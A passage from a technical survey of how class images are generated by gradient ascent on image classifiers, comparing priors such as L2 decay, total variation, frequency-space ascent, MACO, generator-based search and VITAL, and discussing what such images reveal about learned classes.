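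There is also no settled explanation for why the gradients of robust classifiers look meaningful. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that training a network to ignore changes too small for people to notice pushes it toward features that people use. *MAGIC* (2022), which presents a method for generating images with a classifier, cites another conjecture, that adversarial training keeps gradients closer to the set of realistic images. Its classifier is only "quasi-robust", meaning that it was trained against smaller changes and keeps a high accuracy. The method does not test the classifier alone, because it also uses an image generator to narrow down the possible results.

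### Robust classifiers that still give noise

Robustness does not always lead to recognizable images. Galloway and colleagues ran gradient ascent from random noise on publicly available robust classifiers for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. Their training had limited the change to each pixel (to 0.3 for digits, on a scale from 0 to 1) rather than the overall size of the change. For every class, the ascent still produced noise-like images that the classifiers assigned to that class with a probability of 100%. The images contained only hints of the classes, such as a few almost legible digits and some blue near the corners for "ship".

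The weights of the digit network suggest a reason. Of its 32 first-layer filters, 29 were zero and the other three each had a single nonzero weight. Such a filter cannot compare neighbouring pixels. It only scales a pixel and, together with the ReLU's threshold, removes small changes. This made the network robust to changes of up to 0.3 without learning different features. Once the ascent has changed the pixels by more than the threshold, this protection no longer affects the image.

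Galloway and colleagues got better digits by penalizing large network weights during training, which is different from the L2 penalty on the image. With a small three-layer convolutional network and a strong weight penalty, ascent from noise produced plausible digits with probabilities between about 35% and 52%. A version with one-bit weights also produced plausible pen strokes, with probabilities between about 46% and 78%. On CIFAR-10, they combined a weight penalty with adversarial training. The images improved there too, although the network classified only 56% of ordinary photographs correctly.

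The lower probabilities are not strong evidence by themselves, since smaller weights shrink the differences between scores for any image, including real digits. The appearance of the images matters more, and it fits the first version of the fruit example, where a weight penalty would reduce t to zero because t isn't needed to fit the photographs. But handwritten digits are very simple images, and Galloway and colleagues could not extend the approach to larger networks. When they retrained a large CIFAR-10 network with a stronger weight penalty, its accuracy did not exceed 30%.

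Robust training can also lead to a recognizable image of the wrong thing. Santurkar and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish horses from zebras, with the same kind of limit on each pixel. The classifier appeared to associate horses with blue sky, and using it to turn zebras into horses did not work as expected. The same task gave plausible results when the limit was on the overall size of the change instead.

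### Why the L2 penalty helped at all

The L2 penalty treats fine and coarse patterns alike, so it should not make the images look less like noise. But the 2013 images are partly recognizable. Nguyen and colleagues mention dog faces, fox ears and cup handles in them, and their own images also became more recognizable with the penalty. The improvement was limited (Yosinski and colleagues call the 2013 images only "slightly discernible"), but it still needs an explanation.

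Part of the difference may come from when the runs stopped. Without the penalty, Nguyen and colleagues stopped when the probability reached 99.99%. With the penalty, the average probability stayed below this level, so those runs must have ended for another reason and may have been longer. The 2013 images came from maximizing scores, which have no upper limit that would end a run.

The penalty might also help by fading the earliest steps out of the image. Without a penalty, the final image is the starting image plus the sum of all the gradient steps, weighted equally. The early gradients come from an almost featureless image, in which units that respond to eyes or ears are probably still inactive. If the penalty multiplies the image by 0.99 at each step, only 37% of an early step's contribution remains after 100 steps, and less than 1% after 500. The image then consists mostly of recent gradients,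 computed after those units became active.

This is a conjecture, but it would agree with the condition x* = ∇S_c(x*)/(2λ) from the previous section, according to which the finished image depends only on the gradient at that image and not on the path that led there. It would also agree with the result that the penalty can change the pattern only by changing which linear regions the image reaches. Testing the conjecture would require running the ascent with and without the penalty for the same number of steps and measuring how much of each image consists of fine patterns.

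## Adding stronger constraints than L2

The L2 penalty is the same for a patch of smooth sky and a fine checkerboard of equal contrast, so researchers have tried priors that more strongly favour images resembling photographs. The weakest of these only penalize differences between neighbouring pixels. Stronger ones use statistics of real photographs or a second network trained to produce realistic images.

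### Penalizing differences between neighbouring pixels

We can add a second penalty to the row of four pixels, equal to μ times the sum of the squared differences between neighbours. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the last pixel also be a neighbour of the first. The smooth pattern has no differences, so it adds nothing to this penalty. An amount a of the alternating pattern makes neighbours differ by a in all four places, which adds 4μa². The objective becomes

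s − λs² + 3a − (λ + 4μ)a²

and its solutions are

s = 1/(2λ) and a = 3/(2(λ + 4μ))

With λ = 0.5 and μ = 1, the smooth amount stays at 1 while the alternating amount falls from 3 to 1/3. The image changes from (2, −1, 2, −1) to about (0.67, 0.33, 0.67, 0.33), and the alternating pattern's share of the sum of squares drops from 90% to 10%.

The new penalty also weakens edges, because they too consist of differences between neighbours. The row (1, 1, −1, −1)/2, which is bright on the left and dark on the right, has differences in two places. If the classifier's weights contained this pattern with strength 3, the penalty would reduce its amount from 3 to 0.6. That is a smaller reduction than for the alternating pattern, but the class may depend on the edge.

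Mahendran and Vedaldi, in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2015), used a more general version of this penalty, called total variation:

Σ ((x_{i,j+1} − x_{i,j})² + (x_{i+1,j} − x_{i,j})²)^(β/2)

The sum runs over all pixels, with i for the row and j for the column. Setting β = 2 gives the squared differences used above, and β = 1 gives the standard form of total variation. If the brightness rises by 4 along a row, the penalty with β = 1 is 4 whether the rise is a single jump or four steps of 1, so a sharp edge is penalized no more than a gradual change. With β = 2, the penalty is 16 for the single jump and 4 in total for the four steps. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that β = 1 produced isolated spikes in the image, because the network's pooling layers keep only some positions. Setting β = 2 removed the spikes but blurred the edges.

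They were reconstructing photographs from the outputs of a network's layers, which is a different task from raising one class score, but their results still show how a prior can conflict with the objective. For reconstructions from the 1000 class scores, the weakest penalty they tried gave an average error of 5.3%, and one 100 times stronger gave 8.5%. They chose the stronger penalty for the deep layers because it made the images easier to interpret. With a much weaker one, the reconstructions matched the network's outputs very accurately but barely resembled natural images.

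### Blurring and clipping

Yosinski and colleagues applied L2 decay and Gaussian blur between gradient steps. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of nearby pixels.

Blurring is closely related to the penalty on squared differences. In the row of four pixels, a gradient step on that penalty with ημ = 0.05 applies a small blur, replacing each pixel with 0.8 times its own value plus 0.1 times each neighbour's value. This leaves the smooth pattern unchanged and multiplies the edge pattern by 0.8 and the alternating one by 0.6, whereas L2 decay would multiply all three by the same factor. *Feature Visualization* accordingly describes blurring as an L2 penalty that depends on frequency. Blurring also weakens real edges. A bilateral filter reduces this problem slightly because it smooths an image while preserving its edges.

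An image can still have a faint pattern everywhere after decay and blurring, because almost every pixel has a nonzero gradient and can raise the score a little. Yosinski and colleagues wanted the image to show only the main object, so they set unimportant pixels to zero. They used two rules, one for pixels with the smallest norm over the three colours and one for pixels that contribute least to the score. Measuring the contributions exactly would mean setting each pixel to zero in turn and rerunning the network, which takes 51,529 runs for a 227 × 227 image. They instead estimated each pixel's contribution by multiplying its value in each colour by the score's derivative with respect to that value, then adding the three products.

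The two rules can remove different pixels. In a grey image, a pixel with value 2 and derivative 0.5 contributes about 1, while a pixel with value 0.1 and derivative 30 contributes about 3. The first rule would remove the pixel with value 0.1, and the second would remove the pixel with value 2. But at an optimum with only an L2 penalty, the image is proportional to the gradient, so both rules remove the same pixels.

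Too much clipping made the images harder to interpret, and too much decay made the optimization fail. To find settings that worked well together, Yosinski and colleagues tried 300 random combinations and kept four after looking at the results. For "gorilla", the combination with the widest blur gives coarse patterns, the one without blur gives fine detail, and the one that zeroes the half of the pixels with the smallest norms leaves a few important regions. All of these images come from the same classifier, so a reader needs to know the settings before attributing a class image's coarseness to the classifier.

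Choosing settings by eye is a kind of prior. The researchers know which class they are visualizing, so they will tend to keep settings that produce what they expect a gorilla to look like. If the classifier relied on something unexpected, they might have discarded a setting that showed it.

### Random shifts, scaling and rotation

Another approach is to require the image to keep its high score when it is slightly shifted, scaled or rotated. The software makes such changes at random before each gradient step, so the ascent raises the average score over many versions of the image.

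Suppose the row of four pixels stays in place or shifts by one pixel, with equal probability. The shift reverses the alternating pattern, so the pattern contributes 3a to the score half the time and −3a the other half, which averages to zero. The smooth pattern looks the same after the shift, so it keeps its full contribution.

For a linear score, averaging over shifts has the same effect as blurring the weights. In a deep network, it can be more selective than a blur. A beak can still raise the score for a bird after moving two pixels to the left, since birds appear in many positions in the training photographs, but a pattern that raises the score only when it lines up exactly with the network's filters loses its effect when shifted.

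In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues transform the image at each step. They pad it, shift it by up to 16 pixels, scale it by up to 5%, rotate it by up to 5 degrees, shift it again by up to 8 pixels and crop the padding. These transformations don't require a model of photographs, but they assume that small movements don't matter. If a classifier depended on an exact position or angle, the image would not show it.

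### Ascent in frequency space

Olah and colleagues combined these transformations with a change of coordinates. A Fourier transform expresses an image as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine. In the row of four pixels, the smooth pattern is the coarsest wave and the alternating pattern is the finest. The ascent changes the amount of each wave instead of the pixel values, with the amounts rescaled so that all waves have equal energy in typical photographs. Because photographs contain much more of the coarse waves, this rescaling makes the ascent change the coarse waves faster and the fine ones more slowly.

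To see the effect, suppose the software stores the alternating amount as q = 4a. Changing q by one unit changes a by only a quarter, so the derivative of the objective with respect to q is a quarter of the derivative with respect to a. The resulting step in q is again four times as large as the corresponding step in a. Each step therefore changes a by one sixteenth of what it would have been. With λ = 0.5, no penalty on differences and a step size of 0.1, an ascent from zero gives these amounts:

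| Steps | Smooth amount | Alternating amount, ordinary coordinates | Alternating amount, stretched coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 1.95 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.40 |
| 1000 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 2.99 |

Both versions approach the same optimum. The new coordinates describe the same images with different numbers, and each image keeps its score and penalty. An image that no small change could improve in the old coordinates therefore remains one in the new coordinates. (This assumes that the penalty still applies to the pixels. A penalty on q would change the objective and move the optimum.)

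The path matters in practice because a run may stop after ten steps rather than a thousand. A deep network also has many local optima, and the coordinates affect which one the ascent reaches. Olah and colleagues say it's hard to tell whether their method only speeds up the ascent or also acts as a prior. Their images kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, which suggests the ascent was still approaching an optimum. But when they turned off all other priors, the change of coordinates still seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns.

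*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) gets a similar effect by storing the image as a sum of components with resolutions from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224 pixels. The software enlarges all the components to full size, adds them up and optimizes every component at once. An entry in a coarse component affects many pixels, so its derivative combines the derivatives of those pixels.

We can write each pixel in the row of four as the sum of a number shared by all the pixels and a separate number of its own. The gradient for the separate numbers is (2, −1, 2, −1), and the derivative for the shared number is the sum of these entries, 2. One step therefore moves the row in the direction (4, 1, 4, 1). This direction combines the smooth and alternating patterns in the ratio 5 to 3, compared with 1 to 3 before. The separate numbers alone can still produce any image, so this method also changes the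 path of the ascent without ruling out any images.

Fort and Whitaker applied the method to CLIP, a family of models that measure how well an image matches a text, rather than to an ImageNet classifier. They optimized images to match texts such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland", shifting the images by up to 56 pixels and adding noise. Optimizing the pixels directly gave noise-like patterns. Adding the transformations and combining several models gave some structure, but only the full method gave coherent images, whose frequencies were distributed much as in photographs. Part of the images' appearance comes from extra texts used to improve the rendering style and discourage visible writing. The results don't show how well the method would work for a class score.

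### Fixing the strength of each frequency

Ascent in frequency space works less well on some newer networks. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) used it to make ten images for each ImageNet class with a vision transformer. On average, these images had much more energy in high frequencies than photographs do. The researchers did not see this with older networks such as VGG. The method was still in use in 2025, when *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* applied it to three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, and described the transformer's images as more abstract and diffuse.

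Fel and colleagues' solution, MACO, separates each wave's magnitude from its phase. The magnitude is the wave's strength, and the phase determines where its light and dark bands lie. MACO fixes each magnitude at its average over a set of photographs and optimizes only the phases. This choice relies on experiments showing that people are more sensitive to differences in phase than in magnitude.

The photograph row from the section on the L2 penalty, (20, 22, 21, 23), contains 43 of the smooth pattern and −2 of the alternating one, so its score is 43 − 3 × 2 = 37. If these magnitudes are fixed, the ascent can raise the score to 49 by reversing the alternating pattern, but it can't strengthen the pattern. MACO therefore needs no penalty strength, and it uses only two random transformations, cropping and added noise.

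Besides a study with human viewers, Fel and colleagues compared 500 class images per method on three networks. MACO's images were closer to photographs of the class, as measured in the network's intermediate layers. On FID, which measures how much a set of images differs from real photographs, MACO improved on the frequency-space recipe by 2% to 8%. The difference was larger when they tested the images on six other classifiers. For images made with a ResNetV2 network, these classifiers recognized the intended class in 82% to 97% of MACO's images, compared with 20% to 64% for the frequency-space recipe.

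The first two measures favour any method that uses information about photographs. Fel and colleagues excluded learned priors from the comparison for this reason, but MACO's magnitudes come from photographs too. The test with other classifiers is more informative, because an image full of patterns that affect only one network should score poorly on it.

### Searching with an image generator

All these priors mainly control local detail or the overall mix of frequencies, and do little to ensure that an image shows one whole object. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues point out that images for "bell pepper" often contain scattered pieces of several peppers. Adding another shiny green patch raises the score even if the patches don't form a pepper.

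Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016), instead searched for the input of an image generator. Their generator G turns a code y of 4096 numbers into an image. Its developers had trained it to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the outputs of a layer in CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet. They had also trained it against a second network that tried to tell its images from real ones. The search looks for

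y* = arg max S_c(G(y)) − λ||y||

with λ = 0.005. Backpropagation runs from the class score to the image as before, and then continues through the generator to the code. The weights of both networks stay fixed. Nguyen and colleagues also limited each number in the code to a range typical of real photographs, which substantially improved the images.

Many of the results show a single object with natural colours, but generators that started from CaffeNet's convolutional layers produced repeated fragments, much like ascent on pixels. The researchers suggest that each number in a convolutional code affects only a small area, so the search has to adjust different parts of the image without information about the whole. The 4096 numbers, by contrast, come from a fully connected layer, and each depends on the entire image.

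This prior requires a trained generator, and the one they used worked best with CaffeNet. The images were worse for GoogLeNet and worse still for ResNet, which differs more from CaffeNet. A poor image for a new network may therefore come from a mismatch with the generator rather than a gap in what the network has learned. Images of the same class also lacked variety. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* later increased the variety by using a learned prior on the code and adding a little noise at each step.

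### Matching photographs of the class

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, replace the objective. They record the outputs of several of the network's layers on random training photographs of a class, then optimize a new image until its outputs at those layers have a similar distribution.

For each channel (the outputs of one filter at all positions), the method sorts the outputs for the new image and for the photographs from smallest to largest. It then penalizes the squared differences between values of the same rank. Suppose a channel responds to beaks. The photographs might give sorted outputs of (0, 1, 2, 9) at four positions, because a bird has one beak, while an image full of beaks might give (0, 8, 9, 9). The average squared difference is 24.5, so the penalty discourages the repetition that raises the class score in ordinary ascent. Small penalties on total variation and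 the L2 norm remove remaining noise.

Görgün and colleagues compared VITAL with ascent in frequency space, MACO and a third method, DeepInversion, on five networks, including two large vision transformers. They report that VITAL did better in quantitative tests and in a study with human viewers. VITAL takes about 40 seconds to produce a class image, while MACO takes 23 to 28. They acknowledge that all the methods, including VITAL, have trouble with complex spatial arrangements. VITAL's sorting step may contribute to this, because it discards the positions of the outputs.

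To make a class image, the basic version of VITAL matches earlier layers' outputs to those for photographs of the class, without using the class score. Only the choice of photographs determines which class it shows. Swapping the last-layer weights for "lemon" and "lime" would make the classifier confuse the two fruits, but the VITAL image for "lemon" would stay the same. The image shows how the network's earlier layers represent lemons, not what raises the lemon score.

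VITAL can also weight each output by its relevance to a chosen unit, which it estimates by tracing the unit's response backward through the network. Görgün and colleagues introduced this weighting mainly for units inside the network. For example, photographs that activate a unit for birds' beaks may often contain grass too, and the weighting keeps the grass out of the generated image. They also tried it on class units, where it brings the last layer back into the calculation.

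### What comes from the prior and what from the classifier

*Feature Visualization* arranges priors on a scale from none at all to using actual photographs. Images made with weak priors avoid misleading correlations but have less to do with the photographs on which people use the network. Images made with strong priors look realistic, but may contain things that merely tend to appear together with the class. The methods also differ in whether they make some images impossible:

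| Method | Information taken from photographs | Images the search can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation, random shifts | none directly | all |
| Frequency space | typical strength of each wave, colour correlations | all |
| *Direct Ascent Synthesis* | none directly | all |
| MACO | average magnitude of each wave | only those with these magnitudes |
| Image generator | a network trained on ImageNet photographs | only those the generator can produce |
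| VITAL | layer outputs for photographs of the class | all, but the basic version ignores the class score |

Fel and colleagues measured part of the trade-off by removing the random crops and noise from MACO, along with a display mask that had little effect. The average class score rose from 5.1 to 11.7, but the images became less like photographs of their classes, and their distance from those photographs rose from 572 to 707. Realism does not always reduce the score, however. The full MACO did better on both measures than the frequency-space recipe with all its transformations, which scored 3.2 with a distance of 673.

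A more serious problem is that a strong prior can hide what the classifier uses. Suppose a classifier recognizes lemons mainly by a fine pattern that people don't notice. MACO limits this pattern to its average strength in photographs, and a generator may be unable to produce it. The image could then show a convincing lemon but leave out the main evidence for the class. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that realistic images do not necessarily explain a network, and that revealing a misleading feature it has learned may require an image whose frequencies differ from those of photographs.

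Both they and Görgün and colleagues object that one cannot separate a generator's contribution from the classifier's. Nguyen and colleagues had tested this in 2016 by keeping the generator fixed and changing the classifier. They trained three networks, each on 1000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1000 classes of altered photographs. The altered photographs were cut into quarters and shuffled for the first network, had their colour channels swapped for the second, and were blurred for the third. The images generated for the altered classes showed the corresponding cut-up objects, wrong colours or washed-out details, while those for the ordinary classes often looked normal. The generator can therefore produce unrealistic images when the classifier scores them highly.

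This is good evidence against the idea that the generator alone determines the layout, colours and sharpness. But it doesn't show that an ordinary classifier has learned all the structure in the images generated for it. The three networks were each trained to distinguish normal photographs of a class from altered ones, so they had to learn the difference. A classifier trained only on normal photographs, which doesn't have to learn this, might recognize a jaguar by its spots alone. The generator could still add four legs, because spots and legs go together in the generator's training photographs. The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues mentions the 2016 test but still lists as an open problem the risk that powerful priors produce misleading images.

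Results with weaker priors provide separate evidence that classifiers learn some large-scale structure. Using only decay, blurring and clipping, Yosinski and colleagues produced images of beetles whose parts fit together over more than 100 pixels. None of these operations contains information about beetles, so the arrangement of the parts must come from the classifier.

Mahendran and Vedaldi used a similar argument to explain large green areas in many of their reconstructions. Their prior treats all colours equally, and the green remained as they gradually weakened the prior. The green also appeared in reconstructions of ten more photographs without green areas, and with a network trained on photographs of places. They concluded that it came from the network. One can check a class image the same way, by repeating the ascent with a weaker or different prior and looking for the features that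 remain.

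## What the class images showed about learned classes

The 2013 paper contains class images for several ImageNet classes, but Simonyan and colleagues make only one observation about them. They note in a caption "how different aspects of class appearance are captured in a single image". They don't say which aspects or discuss any class individually. Descriptions of what is in the pictures come from later papers.

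### Dog faces, fox ears, cup handles and ostrich heads

Besides the dog faces and cup handles mentioned earlier, Nguyen and colleagues noticed the fox's ears repeated across the image. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) adds the examples of several ostrich heads without bodies and eyes without faces, citing the 2013 paper and one by Mahendran and Vedaldi.

All of these are parts of things, and most help to tell one class from another. For example, a handle distinguishes a cup from a bowl. In 2014, Nguyen and colleagues saw the same selectivity in images produced by an evolutionary algorithm, such as red stitching on white for "baseball" and a grid of buttons for "remote control". Their explanation is that the search only has to produce features that are distinctive for a class, not everything a typical example has. This should hold for gradient ascent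 too.

Researchers disagreed about how recognizable the 2013 images are. Simonyan and colleagues call them "understandable", while two years later Yosinski and colleagues called them only "slightly discernible". Neither group tested this with viewers, and Yosinski and colleagues were introducing their own method, which gave clearer pictures. Recognition also depends on whether the viewer already knows the class. Nguyen and colleagues say that people would not recognize most of their evolved images unprompted, but can often find the relevant features once they know the label.

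### Several aspects in one image

"Aspects of class appearance" could mean the parts of an object, such as ears and a snout, or its variants, such as red and green bell peppers. Maximizing the class score favors combining both kinds, because the score is a weighted sum of the second-to-last layer's outputs and nothing in the objective requires the image to show one possible object. Suppose that, for "bell pepper", a unit for red skin has weight 2, one for green skin has weight 1.5 and one for cut-open peppers has weight 1, and that each can reach an output of 5. A photograph of a whole red pepper then scores 10, but an image that activates all three units scores 22.5.

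In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues treated as a defect what Simonyan and colleagues had noted without criticism. They complained that the images mixed colours, scales and parts inappropriately, and suspected that different areas of an image develop into fragments of different variants of the class. To separate these variants, which they call facets, they recorded the 4096 outputs of the network's second-to-last layer for each of a class's roughly 1300 training photographs. They reduced these outputs to two dimensions and sorted the photographs into ten clusters. For each cluster, they averaged the 15 photographs nearest its centre and started gradient ascent from this blurred average instead of from noise.

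The ten images generated for a class show that a single class unit can respond to very different pictures. Those for "bell pepper" include a single red pepper on white, several red ones together, and green ones on the plant. Those for "grocery store" include rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and the front of the shop seen from the car park. The images for "bow tie" include cats wearing bow ties.

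The starting images contribute to this variety, since an average of 15 photographs of green peppers is already green where the peppers appear. The experiment shows that the unit responds to all these variants, but not that gradient ascent from a blank image would find them. *Feature Visualization* warns of the opposite problem to mixing facets, which is that an optimized image may mislead by showing only one.

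### Why parts repeat

The usual explanation for the many fox ears is that the network tolerates shifts and each extra ear can add to the class score. A filter for ears responds to an ear in any position, and after max-pooling, moving the ear slightly makes no difference.

For example, suppose a filter gives responses at eight positions in a row, pooling combines them in pairs, and the class score is the sum of the four results. An ear that produces a response of 5 at either the first or second position gives (5, 0, 0, 0) after pooling. If each ear is in a different pair, the score is 5 for one ear, 10 for two and 20 for four. The score doesn't depend on how far apart the ears are or whether there is a head between them.

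The L2 penalty further encourages repetition. Four copies at half the contrast have the same sum of squares as one copy at full contrast, because 4 × (1/2)² = 1. If the response is proportional to contrast, the four copies together score twice as much as the single one. The penalty therefore favours many faint ears over one strong one, as long as there is room for them and the fainter copies still activate the filter.

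A real network could learn to lower the class score for a third ear, because its fully connected layers have separate weights for different positions. But the training photographs almost never show an animal with more than two ears, so training does little to produce weights that lower the score for them.

Nguyen and colleagues found direct evidence that extra copies help. When they removed some of the repeated elements from evolved images, the probability of the class fell in many cases, though only slightly (the score may have fallen more). However, the evolutionary algorithm that made these images tends to produce regular patterns anyway, and the researchers did not repeat the test on images made by gradient ascent.

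The evidence about shifts is less direct. Yosinski and colleagues built a tool that displays a network's responses to live video, and found that units in the fifth layer kept detecting faces and shoulders as a person moved in front of the camera. This fits the explanation, but the role of pooling remains an assumption because the finding doesn't separate its effect from that of applying the same filter everywhere.

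Gradient ascent also contributes to repetition. In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues pointed out that a gradient step for "ostrich" strengthens the ostriches already in the image and also starts new fragments elsewhere, without separating the two effects. They therefore began with strong smoothing, which tends to produce one blurry object in the middle, and then updated the central pixels for more steps than the edges. The results had far fewer duplicates, although the method does not guarantee a single object.

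In 2014, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune took the repetition to suggest that networks learn small and medium-sized features rather than the overall structure of objects. In 2016, they wrote that the more coherent new images support the view that classifiers also learn "more holistic information" about typical examples. Some of that coherence may come from starting with averaged photographs, so the beetles that Yosinski and colleagues produced without them are better evidence. The 2013 images alone can't show whether networks learn overall structure, because a network that recognizes whole foxes may still give a higher score to a field of ears than to a whole fox.

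### The dumbbell with an arm

A class image can also contain things that are not part of the object. *Inceptionism*, a Google blog post from June 2015 by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, showed images for several classes, made by gradually changing random noise. The method used a prior that made neighbouring pixels correlated, as in photographs. One network's images for "dumbbell" contained dumbbells, but always with a muscular arm attached.

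Mordvintsev and colleagues concluded that the network had failed to separate the object from its usual context. They had hoped it would learn what matters and ignore the rest. A fork, for example, needs a handle and a few tines but can be any colour. To explain the failure, they suggested that "maybe" the network had never been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it. They did not report how many of the training photographs contained arms, or how the network scored a dumbbell on its own.

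The pictures are good evidence that arm-like patterns raise the dumbbell score, since a preference for smooth images contains no information about arms. They are weaker evidence that the network confuses arms with dumbbells. Suppose that a dumbbell adds 8 to the score, an arm adds 3, and an image needs 6 to be classified as "dumbbell". The network then recognizes a dumbbell lying on the floor and rejects an empty arm. If the two values are swapped, it misses the dumbbell and accepts the arm. The ascent draws an arm in both cases, so we can't tell from the picture alone which case we have.

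Even so, without the picture, the researchers might not have thought to check the photographs for arms. They suggest that visualization can help correct such problems in training, but they do not describe retraining this network.

### Chollet's local textures

Chollet's VGG16 images for "magpie" and "sea snake" resembled the animals in local textures at most. He concluded that people should not assume a network understands what a magpie is just because it classifies magpies accurately. In his view, such a network has learned a hierarchy of filters and a mapping from certain combinations of their responses to labels.

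This is compatible with the Google interpretation. The dumbbell images are about which objects in a photograph affect the score, while Chollet's are about how much the arrangement of the objects' parts matters. A network could rely on both context and texture, for example by responding to patches of skin next to patches of metal.

The two sets of images are somewhat inconsistent, because a recognizable arm is more than a texture. But the experiments used different networks, and only Google's used a prior that favours smooth shapes. Chollet's ascent also stopped being useful once the class probability was close to 1, so it may have ended before any larger structure could develop.

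Chollet's conclusion is also harder to support with a class image than the one about dumbbells. If an arm appears, the ascent probably drew it because it raised the score. If the shape of a magpie does not appear, the shape might still raise the score, and the ascent may simply have found feathers easier to add. A missing feature is therefore much weaker evidence than a visible one. (Chollet now labels the post "very outdated".)

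### What one class image proves

A class image proves that at least one input, the image itself, gets a high score for the class, provided that someone has computed the score. If the ascent has converged, the image also shows that no small change would improve the penalized objective. Simonyan and colleagues describe the image as the network's notion of the class, which is a stronger claim.

A class image can include features that aren't necessary for recognizing the class. In the first dumbbell example, the image includes an arm, but the network recognizes a dumbbell without one.

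A class image need not look like a typical photograph of the class. Gradient ascent changes the image to raise the class score, regardless of how often the resulting features occur in photographs. The image for a fox class, for example, can show a whole field of ears, which no photograph of a fox does.

**A class image can leave out patterns that also raise the class score.** In a simple example, the score for "bell pepper" is the larger of 3r and 2.9g, where r and g are the amounts of two non-overlapping patterns, a red pepper and a green one. With an L2 penalty of λ = 0.5 on these amounts, the best image has r = 3 and g = 0. It contains no green, although a green pepper of the same contrast scores 8.7, compared with 9 for the red one.

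As with the hartebeest and the impala, another class can score higher than the target. For some of the "grocery store" images that Nguyen and colleagues made in 2016, the network ranked "custard apple" or "fig" first and "grocery store" second. The researchers point out that many training photographs of grocery stores show rows of fruit, so this ranking is not necessarily a mistake.

### Class images that pathologists had to label

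In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) asked whether experts could name the class of an unlabelled image. Their classifier used UNI, a vision transformer that other researchers had trained on pathology images. The team kept UNI's weights fixed and trained only a final layer, using 100,000 small images of stained tissue from 86 colorectal cancer slides. The images belonged to nine classes, such as fat, smooth muscle and tumour.

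They maximized each class score from random starts for 8192 steps, using the frequency-space coordinates described earlier. They report that maximizing the raw score gave the most recognizable images, as Simonyan and colleagues had found. Four pathologists then labelled both real and generated images.

The study measured the pathologists' agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.75 for real tissue and 0.31 for class images. If all nine labels were equally common, two pathologists would have chosen the same label for about 78% of the real images and 39% of the class images.

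Some classes remained easy to identify. The images for fat had large empty-looking spaces, and those for lymphocytes, a type of immune cell, had dense clusters of small nuclei. The pathologists had more trouble telling smooth muscle from the connective tissue around a tumour, which also look similar in real samples. In a second experiment, with eleven types of cancer, they agreed very little on the exact type.

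Gustav and colleagues attribute much of the ambiguity to the tissue, because the classes that experts confuse in real samples also overlap inside the network. This can't explain the whole drop from 0.75 to 0.31, since the nine classes were the same in both cases. Either the classifier or the process of making the images must have lost some information. Agreement also shows only that experts read an image the same way, not that the classifier relies on what they see. Gustav and colleagues describe the images as exploratory summaries rather than causal explanations of decisions.

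### Background in images of learned concepts

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, found something similar to the dumbbell's arm and checked it by other means. For each of 148 concepts, such as "car" or "horse", they trained a small linear classifier, called a probe, to tell 50 photographs with the concept from 50 without it. The probe's inputs were the outputs of a late layer in an ImageNet ResNet-50, so its weights define a direction in the space of those outputs. They then optimized images to make the layer's outputs point in that direction, rather than to maximize a class score.

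The images for ordinary probes contained a lot of background, such as water for "boat", roads for "car" and grass or hay for "horse". Images for probes trained to match the outline of the object in each photograph contained less background.

To test whether ordinary probes depend on such clues, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues collected photographs that a probe had wrongly classified as containing a concept. They then trained a second probe to recognize these photographs. Its training data included no positive examples of the concept, but it still detected the concept with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. When they removed the second probe's direction from the first probe's direction for "car", roads and plants became much less prominent in the optimized image.

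This is stronger evidence than the dumbbell images, because the accuracy test doesn't depend on how someone interprets a picture. But it doesn't show that background alone is responsible, because a probe for horses may misclassify a photograph of a cow as a horse, and the second probe could then learn about legs and fur as well as grass.

### Using the score instead of the picture

Ukaye, Tastan and colleagues (2026), in *Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning*, use the 2013 objective without looking at the images. In federated learning, several participants, such as hospitals, train a shared model without sharing their data. Each trains a copy on its own data, and a server averages the copies. The server must choose a weight for each copy, ideally without relying on the participants' claims about their data.

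For every copy and every class, the server starts from random noise and takes 200 steps to maximize the class score with an L2 penalty. It records only the score reached. The idea is that a model trained on many examples of a class can reach a high score for it, while a model that has hardly seen the class cannot. The server subtracts the previous shared model's average score, sets negative results to zero, and calculates each participant's share of the total for each class. A participant's weight is its average share.

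For instance, if participant A has results of 6 and 0 for two classes and participant B has 6 and 3, they share the first class equally and B gets all of the second, so their weights are 0.25 and 0.75. This gives more influence to a hospital that is the only one with cases of a rare disease.

The method gave the best accuracy in 10 of 11 comparisons with four other ways of weighting the copies. On FedISIC, a set of medical images, its accuracy averaged over the classes was 70.2%, compared with 62.6% for the next best method. In a CIFAR-10 test where some participants held rare classes, it classified 61.2% of the rare-class images correctly, compared with 40.0% when every copy had equal weight. Using the scores to estimate which classes each participant had was also more accurate than assuming an equal mix.

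These results suggest that the score gradient ascent reaches contains information about the training data even if the image is unrecognizable, though it does not identify the features the model learned. Simonyan and colleagues did not report this score for their images. The comparison requires the copies' scores to be on similar scales, and Ukaye and colleagues warn that a model with badly calibrated confidence can distort the comparison.

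## Testing what a class image is taken to show

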